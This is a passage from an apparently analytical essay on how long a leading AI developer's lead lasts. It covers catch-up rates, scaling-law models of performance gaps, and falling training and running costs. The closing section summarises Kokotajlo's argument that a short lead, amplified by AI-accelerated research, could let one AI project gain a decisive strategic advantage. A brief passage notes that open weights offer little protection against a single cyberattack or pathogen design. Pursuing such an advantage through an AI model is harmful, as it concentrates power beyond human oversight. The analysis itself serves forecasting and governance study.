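| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13-fold (4 to 63) |

The two forecasts differ less than the argument in the comments suggests. Shah added that he expected this target to overstate true catch-up progress, partly because of tuning to benchmarks.

The forecasts can't be settled as written, because the index changed. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced several tests that the leading models had mastered, and the best models then scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* reported that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored only 32.9 on the new scale. On 6 August 2026, less than eight weeks before the deadline, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the top model, Claude Opus 5, at 63, so no model of any size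 had reached 65. Further changes followed, and the current version has nine tests, most of them long tasks that models carry out with software tools.

Looking for models that score above 32.9 on the newer scale gives only a rough idea of what happened. A chart on software developer Simon Willison's weblog shows DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mid-2026 model, at 50 points and about three cents per task. That score is far above the old model's level, but the low running cost doesn't indicate how much computation the training took.

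Epoch AI's capabilities index would be a better way to score the forecasts, because it is designed to keep a single scale as tests are added and dropped. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model a score of 144. Someone with good estimates of training computation could look for the smallest training run that had reached 144 by 29 September 2026. A result near 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP would support the old threefold rate, and one near 2 × 10^23 FLOP would support Scher's.

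### Whether small training runs gain as much

The formula for T uses the same g for every follower, which is wrong if better methods save less computation in small training runs than in large ones.

The most detailed study of this question is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most replacements less than doubled the computation. The gains also overlapped. Together, all the changes since the LSTM reduced computation by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they would have given if their separate gains had multiplied. Even after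 adding published estimates for methods they couldn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small runs.

Large runs seem to account for much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their small experiments to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed 352-fold, a new way of dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text contributed 3.7-fold, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold. In very small runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only 20-fold, less than better hardware would give over ten years. Over the 11 years, the gains are about 2.1-fold a year for the larger runs and 1.3-fold a year for the small ones.

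These results also cast doubt on what the older estimates measured. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, so researchers who compare ever larger Transformers with an old LSTM will see efficiency rise every year and may assume that people keep inventing better methods. In one example, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and by 0% when compared with ordinary Transformers. This kind of growth comes from training larger models, so it doesn't help a follower that wants to repeat a fixed capability.

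Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as proof that the usual model of algorithmic progress is wrong. Epoch AI gives it considerable weight but doesn't think it settles the matter, partly because of the long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues note that little research exists on how to scale up LSTMs, so better-tuned ones might narrow the gap.

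Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances take a lot of computation to find and test. His team combined three methods that help at any scale and got a 3.5-fold saving on a small model, whereas he estimates the Transformer's advantage in large runs at 10-fold to 50-fold. A reader of the essay objected that researchers first found the Transformer and the two other largest advances it discusses in experiments that would take about an hour on one modern chip. The reader also pointed out that the team had tested only one method that it classed as depending on scale. If the objection is right, a poor follower could discover such methods itself, but it would still gain less from them than a developer that can afford large runs.

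Other evidence suggests that small developers do benefit from rapid progress. Scher's lines for the two lowest scores fall 16-fold and 70-fold a year. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the computation needed for a low score fell about 5-fold a year among the main developers and about 40-fold a year with small developers included, if the decline is spread evenly over the sample period. These results probably differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues because the latter tested mainly network design and training methods. They ran no experiments on training data and didn't study post-training, and Epoch AI suspects that better data, including data generated by stronger models, accounts for most recent progress. Costs may therefore fall much faster for a small developer that can learn from a strong model's outputs than for one that can't. Ho and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whether the rate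 depends on scale but didn't have enough data.

If g is lower for small budgets, T increases most for the poorest followers, because they have the largest gap to close and their costs fall most slowly. The rates in this table are invented to show the size of the effect.

| Spending ratio | g for this follower | Lead | Lead if g were 20 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 20 | 9 months | 9 months |
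| R = 100 | 5 | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| R = 1,000 | 2 | 10 years | 2.3 years |

If g were the same for everyone, each further factor of ten in spending would add nine months to the lead. But in this example, the second factor adds about two years and the third about seven. A leader would have little time before its richest rivals caught up, but much longer before a small group could train an equivalent model by itself.

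## Diminishing returns: the lead in time grows while the lead in performance shrinks

A small group that must wait ten years to train an equivalent of the leader's model can train a cheaper one now, and it may be nearly as good. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that "meek" models, those built on a small budget, will eventually perform nearly as well as the leader's, because each further increase in computation improves performance by less. By their numbers, however, the time a follower needs to match the leader's newest model also grows each year.

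### A growing budget against a fixed one

In Gundlach and colleagues' model, both developers start with $1,000 for training. The follower's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. They derive this rate from the largest training runs, whose computation grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Each year, a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, so spending grew by a factor of 5 / 1.4 = 3.57.

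Both developers benefit equally from cheaper computation and better algorithms. For algorithms, the model uses the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of 2.8-fold a year before rounding. Mertens and colleagues later found that progress shared by all developers made computation 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold.

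A scaling law converts effective compute, C, into prediction error, or loss, L:

L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. The first term is the avoidable error, and each tenfold increase in C removes 30% of it. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 10^17 operations, so $1,000 buys 10^20 and leaves an avoidable error of 0.85. After t years, the difference between the two developers' losses is

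gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap is zero at the start, when both have the same budget. It grows as the leader spends more, then shrinks as both models approach the limit of 1.7.

It peaks when the two losses are falling equally fast. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives

ln 3.92 × 3.92^(−0.155t) = ln 14 × 14^(−0.155t)

Dividing one side by the other leaves 3.57^(0.155t) = ln 14 / ln 3.92 = 1.93, so t is about 3.3 years. In general, if g is the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability, l the yearly growth of the leader's budget and α the exponent of the scaling law, the peak comes at

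t = ln(ln(gl) / ln g) / (α ln l)

Gundlach and colleagues call this the inflection time, although it is a maximum.

The follower's starting budget affects the size of the performance gap but not how long the gap takes to peak. That time is counted from the year when the budget was last enough to train a frontier model, which for $1,000 was 2017. For a follower with the training budget of GPT-2, perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the gap is estimated to peak in the early to mid 2020s. The year in which a lead starts to shrink therefore depends on the follower's budget.

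### How both results can be true

Gundlach and colleagues don't calculate a lead time, but we can apply the formula for T to their numbers. After t years the spending ratio R is 3.57^t, and the follower's costs fall by a factor of 3.92 a year, so T = t × ln 3.57 / ln 3.92 = 0.93t. The lead time grows by about 0.93 years every year. The table gives illustrative values for both measures.

| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Time the follower needs to match the leader's current model |
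|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.20 | 3.1 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 18.6 years |

Between the peak and year 10, the lead time triples while the gap in loss more than halves. This is possible because the follower's progress slows down. To match the leader's model of year 3.3, the follower has to lower its loss by 0.20, which it does at an average of 0.065 a year. Matching the model of year 10 takes a reduction of only 0.09, but by then the follower's loss falls by less than 0.01 a year.

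The gap also can't be larger than the follower's avoidable error. By year 10 that error has fallen to 0.10, so even a leader with unlimited money could be at most 0.10 ahead.

The lead time matters to a government that wants to know how long only one company will have a particular dangerous capability, while a customer choosing between two models today cares about the difference in performance. Gundlach and colleagues describe the period of large performance gaps as a "governance window", when rules can target a few developers and those developers can work out safety procedures. For a capability that appears suddenly at some level of loss, the window is instead the lead time, which may remain long even when the average performance gap has become small.

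The 18.6-year lead isn't realistic, because the leader would have to spend about as much as the whole world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues also tried letting the leader's investment stagnate after five years and found little effect on the gap in loss. As an illustration, if the leader's budget stops growing after year five, the gap in year 10 is 0.06 instead of 0.09. The lead time is affected much more, because it stops growing at 4.7 years.

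Real followers' budgets grow too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But it tentatively guesses that the overall gap in computation between Chinese and American developers hasn't changed much over time, and that the gap in capabilities has stayed similar for that reason. If R were constant, the lead time wouldn't grow, and the gap in loss would shrink from the start.

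### How much the dates depend on the inputs

A smaller exponent α stretches the rise and fall of the gap over more years but doesn't change the lead time. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older scaling law, the formula gives a peak at 9.1 years (the paper gives about 10). After 20 years the gap would still be about two-thirds of its maximum, compared with 6% for an exponent of 0.155.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives some reason to prefer the newer law. It attributes a related disagreement between the two original studies, over how large a model to train with a given amount of computation, mainly to the older study's small models and its way of counting parameters. The newer exponent is also uncertain, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured an exponent of 0.093 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, and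 cites another study that found 0.092 to 0.106. These values put the peak at about five to six years. In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray reports a peak after roughly five years, which fits these exponents better than the paper's main one.

The performance gap peaks sooner when algorithms improve faster. If both developers' algorithms improved 16-fold a year, Scher's median for the catch-up rate, the gap would peak after 1.7 years at only 0.11, and the lead time would grow by about five months a year. The 16-fold rate probably overstates how well the follower would do, because the leader's own progress may be slower than the catch-up rate. But the result shows that the model's 2.8-fold rate gives a conservative estimate of how quickly the developers' performance converges.

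Progress that favours large training runs has the opposite effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which shares several authors with the Meek Models paper, found gains of only about 1.3-fold a year in very small runs. If the follower's algorithms improved that slowly while the leader's effective compute still grew 14-fold a year, the gap would peak at 0.43 after 4.7 years and still be 0.13 after 20 years. This is an extreme case, because a $1,000 run is much larger than the runs behind the 1.3-fold figure.

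### What a difference in loss is worth

Loss measures how much probability a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text. A gap of 0.20 in loss means the leader's model typically gave the right token 22% more probability than the follower's, and a gap of 0.01 means about 1% more.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of the two models predicts human writing better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula comes to 2.65 divided by the gap, which is about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 220 after 20 years. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, concludes that users will find it harder and harder to tell the models apart. That seems right for ordinary users, who are far from ideal observers, but a statistical test could still separate the models easily, since 220 tokens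 is only a paragraph or two.

To get closer to measuring usefulness, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating each model's estimated loss to its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With this curve, the two developers' scores start close together, move far apart, and then converge. The fitted scores level off at 80% because no model in the data had scored higher, so the curve is unreliable near a perfect score.

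Later experiments mostly support using loss as a measure of ability, if the models learn from the same data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different strategies for stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve linking loss to test results. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a study in which models trained on the same data had equal capabilities when their loss was equal, even if their designs differed. But they also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of individual tasks improved predictably with scale. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with lower loss after pre-training sometimes did worse on later tasks.

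Competing developers usually don't train on the same data, so a small gap in loss is weaker evidence of a small gap in ability. A small average difference can also hide an important skill. If arithmetic affected one token in a thousand, and being able to calculate lowered a model's loss on those tokens by 3, its average loss would fall by only 0.003. The gap of 0.01 in year 20 could therefore include several such skills. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem themselves, also using arithmetic.

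### Tasks with many steps

Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks with many steps by raising the MMLU score to the power of the number of steps, since every step has to succeed. The more steps a task had, the longer the leader's advantage lasted. The largest difference in success rates shrank, but mainly because of the 80% ceiling. At 80% per step, a five-step task succeeds only 33% of the time.

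Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, directly tested models on long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and smaller ones failed sooner. The benefit of size showed no sign of diminishing, although the experiment included at most four sizes from any one model family.

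Reasoning helped much more than model size. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in a single turn, while the reasoning model R1 could complete more than 100. DeepSeek is a follower, so although size alone would widen a lead on long tasks, followers may narrow it by copying a good method.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up to the Meek Models paper by the same research group, generalizes the contrast between short and long tasks. If a measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the performance gap eventually closes even when the leader's effective compute grows exponentially faster. If it has no upper limit, the gap closes only when the measure rises more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. This is extremely slow, since log log C rises by the same small amount each time C is squared.

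The length of task a model can complete has no upper limit. The paper illustrates this with the time horizon, which the research group METR defines as the human working time required for tasks that a model completes half the time. It assumes that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. The values below follow from its formulas.

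| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on four-hour tasks | Follower's success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

The paper describes these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. They show the same two developers converging on one measure and diverging on another. In year 10, a programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours would hardly notice the difference between the two developers' AIs, but a company that wants to hand over whole projects would notice it.

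### Evidence from models grouped by size

Gundlach and colleagues had no good estimates of the computation used to train real models, so they grouped models by their number of parameters. Models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, and the researchers expect the gap between them and the best models to peak around 2027. Up to 2025, the gap in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, seemed constant or growing.

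They call these data inconclusive. Parameter counts were available only for open models, and developers often train small models for an unusually long time or distil them from larger ones, so size is a poor guide to training cost. A growing gap before 2027 also fits both their model and one in which the gap grows forever. When they instead compared the best model overall with the best in a fixed price range, the gap was largest in 2023 and 2024, which doesn't fit the training model's forecast.

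### New kinds of training and direct competition

The model assumes that both developers train their AI systems to predict the same body of human text. As these systems improve, they pick up rarer and narrower abilities from the text, until little is left to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether this still holds when systems learn from synthetic data, which other AI systems generate, or by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards for success. A leader could use its extra computation to learn skills that aren't in human text, and the limit of 1.7 wouldn't apply to those.

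This doubt is more serious now that reinforcement learning is a standard way to teach models to reason. Epoch AI notes that strong reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires a model to learn from its own large-scale trial and error. A follower that copies the leader's outputs will therefore probably still have to pay for some of this training itself.

Direct competition is another exception. In board games such as Hex and Connect Four, researchers have found that a program's rating rises steadily with the logarithm of its training computation. If the leader's computation keeps growing faster, its rating advantage over the follower also grows, and it wins nearly every game between them. The advantage disappears against a fixed opponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a more expensive chess program has little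 left to gain against humans.

Even in games between two programs, returns may diminish as both approach perfect play. But when a government contract goes to the highest-scoring model, even a tiny lead can win it.

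## Training and running costs that fall at different rates

The calculations so far count mainly the cost of training, which a developer pays once per model. Running costs are extra and grow with every use, so winning a government contract does little for a developer that can't afford to run its model for the customer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that serving more users reduces the training cost per user but not the running cost. A follower that wants to do everything the leader does therefore has to pay both to make an equivalent model and to run it on the same scale.

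According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure covers both training and running models.

If training and running costs fell at the same rate, adding them together would only change R. But they fall for partly different reasons. Cheaper chips lower both, while software that generates text with less computation mainly lowers running costs.

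### The price of repeating a test result

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast running costs fall. To find the price of running a whole test, they multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it had used in Epoch AI's tests. The token prices cover April 2024 to October 2025 and come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. The tests were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering).

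They then removed every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, and estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell among the remaining models.

| Test | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open models | Open models, without the effect of cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
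| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year. The software engineering result is based on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

A separate estimate for open models is useful because a company can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, without any improvement in technology. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Open-model prices fell just under 5-fold a year, and dividing that by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves about 3-fold for better algorithms. A follower that runs its own model also gains from cheaper chips, but not from a rival's shrinking profits, so the open-model figure that includes hardware is probably the most useful for estimating a lead.

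The rate of decline also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A lead consists of new capabilities, so the average rate may understate how quickly their running costs fall at first.

Some of the progress on these tests came from spending more per test. Among the models in the main analysis, controlling for price cut the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond by about half. The models that set records improved 48% faster than this price-adjusted trend, so roughly a third of their progress was associated with higher spending. The corresponding figures for SWE-bench Verified and AIME were only 12% and 14%. The GPQA Diamond result is uncertain, because only seven models set records, and controlling for price among those seven alone made almost no difference.

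### Why tokens get cheaper faster than answers

The price of running a model on a task is its price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how fast the price per token was falling. For each of six benchmarks and a range of scores, it listed the cheapest models that had reached the score and fitted a line to their prices. The prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 beat its score on GPQA Diamond at $0.12 per million tokens.

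These estimates leave out reasoning models, which write far more tokens than others to answer the same question. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more per answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are so much lower. Another is that they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. They also suggest that Epoch AI's data include the technology's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. This explanation looks weak, since Epoch AI found faster falls after January 2024 than before.

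Token counts matter less if reasoning models are excluded. In the six cases where Epoch AI compared the fall in cost per token with the fall in cost per completed test, the largest difference was between 400-fold and 200-fold a year. Epoch AI now considers its 2025 estimates poor evidence for the cost of a fixed capability, because they omit reasoning models and because tuning to popular tests probably affects them more than usual.

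The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall, which can lower the total cost even when each token is more expensive. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or 5-fold a year.

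### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI's latest figure is higher. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

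In their best-known example, the price fell much faster than average. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, which works out at about 90-fold a year.

Zhu (2026) reaches a very different result in *The Price of Intelligence* by measuring the average price of models at a given capability rather than the lowest price. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or only 1.7-fold. All of the fall happened in 2025, mostly in a few months when new models came out. He could not establish any fall in the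 price per completed task.

Zhu's result for tasks doesn't refute Roodman's, because Zhu had token counts from only one date, in mid-2026, and his data cover just 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their performance in Epoch AI's data. But the difference between average and cheapest models can't explain all of the disagreement about how fast costs fall, because even the lowest token prices in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability required.

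| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | cheapest token at a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | whole test at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI (February 2026) | a given capability, rough estimate | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman | cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | average token at a given capability | 1.7-fold |

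Prices not adjusted for quality fall more slowly than most of these. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or about 4-fold a year.

The rates of 5-fold to 13-fold best describe a follower's situation, because a follower can choose the cheapest way to do a task. But all of these studies use prices, and Zhu warns that subsidies and pricing strategy may make prices very different from costs. A rival's discounts don't lower the costs of a follower that runs its own chips.

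### From cheaper running to a larger model

The Meek Models paper also considers people who only want to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a user who can pay one cent per million tokens, and ask how good a model that user can afford as prices fall. They assume prices fall 9-fold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates.

1. The cost of generating a token depends mainly on the number of parameters, so if running gets ten times cheaper, the user can run a model ten times as large.
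2. For the best use of computation, a developer that makes a model ten times as large should also train it on about ten times as much text.
3. Training computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the larger model takes 10 × 10 = 100 times as much.

A tenfold fall in running costs therefore lets a user run a model trained with a hundred times as much computation, which halves the avoidable error under the paper's scaling law. If running costs fall 9-fold a year, the training computation behind the user's model grows 81-fold a year. Better training algorithms multiply that by 2.8, so the user's effective compute grows about 227-fold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold.

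The user therefore catches up with the leader's newest model, not just an old one. If the user's model starts with a thousandth of the leader's effective compute, it catches up after about two and a half years. After that, the user runs the leader's model and can't gain any further.

This works only if somebody has already trained the larger model and offers it at cost. An independent follower doesn't get this gain, because it would have to pay for the hundredfold training run itself.

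The factor of 100 is also probably too high for real models, since many small ones are trained on far more text than the rule in step 2 recommends. If the amount of text stayed the same, a model ten times as large would take only ten times the computation to train. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a distilled model as equivalent to the large one it imitates, but distilled models tend to be less reliable outside familiar tests.

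The calculation also counts some progress twice. Better training lets a small model match an older large one, which lowers the price of running a given capability, but the calculation also includes better training as a separate factor. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the resulting overestimate but consider it small.

A simple test is to drop the separate factor. The user's effective compute then grows 81-fold a year, still much faster than the leader's 14-fold. If prices fall 5-fold a year, it grows 25-fold, so the user still catches up, but more slowly. At Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold, it would grow less than 3-fold, or about 8-fold with the separate factor restored, and the user would fall further behind in either case. The conclusion that low-budget users catch up therefore holds despite most of the technical objections, but it fails if prices fall as slowly as Zhu's rate.

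### A lead that depends on two rates

These papers treat training and running separately. The calculation in this part combines them and is an illustration that comes from none of them.

Suppose that when the leader reaches a capability, it costs K to train the model and U to run it on the leader's scale for a year. The training cost falls by a factor of g_K each year and the running cost by a factor of g_U. A follower with a budget of B catches up when the two remaining costs together fit its budget:

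K / g_K^t + U / g_U^t = B

The single-rate formula for T applies when one of the costs is zero. If both costs are present, T usually has no simple formula, but trying a few values of t gives the answer quickly.

Let K and U both be 1,000, let training get 10 times cheaper each year and running 5 times cheaper, and give the follower a budget of 100. After one year, training alone would use the whole budget, and running would cost another 200. After about 1.6 years, training costs 25 and running 75, so the follower can afford both. If we counted only training, the lead would be 1.0 year.

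| Follower's budget | Lead if only training counted | Lead if only running counted | Lead with both | Running's share of the final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 75% |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 88% |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 4.3 years | 4.3 years | 95% |

The poorer the follower, the less the training cost matters, because training has become almost free by the time the follower can afford the running cost. Having to pay for both extends the lead by at most about five months beyond what the more restrictive cost alone would give. This is because the follower can pay for both once each costs no more than half its budget, which requires at most one extra halving of the slower-falling cost. If that cost falls 5-fold a year, it halves in about five months.

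A better estimate of how fast training costs fall may hardly change the length of the lead. Even if training became free overnight, the follower with a budget of 100 would still wait 1.4 years. How fast running costs fall matters much more in this example. The lead is 1.2 years at Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year and 4.5 years at Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold.

Training costs could be the ones that fall more slowly. If the computation needed for training falls only 3-fold a year, the lowest of the main estimates, training gets about 4.5 times cheaper a year once better chips are included. Running costs fall much faster than that at Roodman's rate. Long leads would then depend on the cost of training.

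The example also overstates the difficulty for commercial followers, because it assumes that they pay a full year's running costs from a fixed budget. A company with paying customers can cover much of U from its sales. The full cost applies to uses that bring in no money directly, such as a government searching its own software for security holes, or a developer using its models for research.

### Followers that avoid one of the costs

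A follower that can download the model pays only to run it. If the leader in the example publishes its weights at once, K drops out, and the follower can match the leader's full use after 1.4 years instead of 1.6. Open weights therefore save little time for a follower that wants to run the model on a huge scale. For this reason, Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that open weights would matter somewhat less if developers came to rely on using much more computation each time they run a model.

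A follower that wants to use the capability only a thousandth as much as the leader starts with a running cost of 1 instead of 1,000, so nearly all of its wait is for training to get cheaper.

| Follower with a budget of 100 | Leader's full scale of use | A thousandth of that use |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| Downloads the leader's model | 1.4 years | no wait |

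The last case is the dangerous one because someone who wants to carry out a single cyberattack or design one pathogen doesn't need a data centre full of chips. Once the weights are public, the high running costs of large deployments offer little protection against such attacks.

A high cost per use could offer protection for a while. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but at first only for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A small business might have to wait for the price to fall, but a criminal group that expected to steal millions could pay the original $50,000.

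### How reasoning models move the cost

Reasoning models cost more to run because they generate more tokens, but they can reach a given score with less training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on GPQA and two mathematics tests, a similar model without reasoning would have needed ten times the training computation to do as well.

The Meek Models paper uses a simple hypothesis that performance depends on training computation multiplied by the computation spent on each answer, so a developer can halve one and double the other without changing performance. The two Qwen models in Scher's comparison come close to this pattern, because the saving in training and the extra running cost were both about elevenfold. The hypothesis can't always hold, because a weak model can't do some tasks however long it works on them.

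In an invented example, a developer can spend $100 million on training a model that answers questions for 1 cent each, or $10 million on one that reasons at length and costs 10 cents a question. The second model saves $90 million in training but costs 9 cents more per question, so it is cheaper overall for up to a billion questions. A follower that needs to answer only a few questions should choose the second model and may catch up much earlier, but a follower that wants to serve as many people as the leader gains nothing from it.

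Training and running costs are also harder to separate than before, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on practice problems. Gundlach and colleagues note that more expensive answers make this training more expensive too. Conversely, cheaper running makes this training cheaper and moves g_K closer to g_U. Ord stresses that the consequences for governance depend on whether the extra running happens inside the developer's laboratory or when customers use the model.

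Ord and Epoch AI disagree somewhat about how lasting the shift will be. Ord argues that reinforcement learning works mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so developers have to pay for the gains every time a model is used. He estimated from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, that matching the benefit of 100 times more computation per answer would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI accepts much of the argument but finds the data thin, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the computation axis. It mainly replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly after a model with that capability comes out.

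That reply holds for old capabilities, but each new record-setting model has cost more to run than the last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on their three tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. A follower with a fixed budget per question therefore waits longer to match each new record. If the price of a fixed result falls 5-fold a year, that wait grows each year by about 8 months when the cost of the best model rises 3-fold a year, and by about 22 months when it rises 18-fold.

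Rising costs are less of an obstacle when the AI is doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates a model that costs more because it does a larger job from one that costs more relative to what a human would charge for the same job. An AI that costs ten times as much to run on a task that would take a person ten times as long is no worse value than before. Larger tasks don't explain why record scores on GPQA Diamond became more expensive, because the questions stayed the same.

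## A leader whose research speeds up

The calculations so far assume that costs fall at a steady rate. But AI that does AI research could speed up progress, perhaps mostly for the developer that has it first. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a short lead might then be enough to take over the world. He started from researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

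Kokotajlo reasoned that at several moments in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of about a year are normal in technology, so he put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

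Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the usual objection that such a project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use its own hoard and everything that anyone has published. Suppose the leader finds 12 ideas a year, 20 rivals find 10 each, and everyone hoards half of what they find. The leader's advantage over any one rival then grows by one idea a year, although the leader makes only 12 of the world's 212 discoveries each year.

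Leaks could give rivals the discoveries the leader has hoarded, but Kokotajlo didn't expect spying to get 10 to 100 times faster along with research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company.

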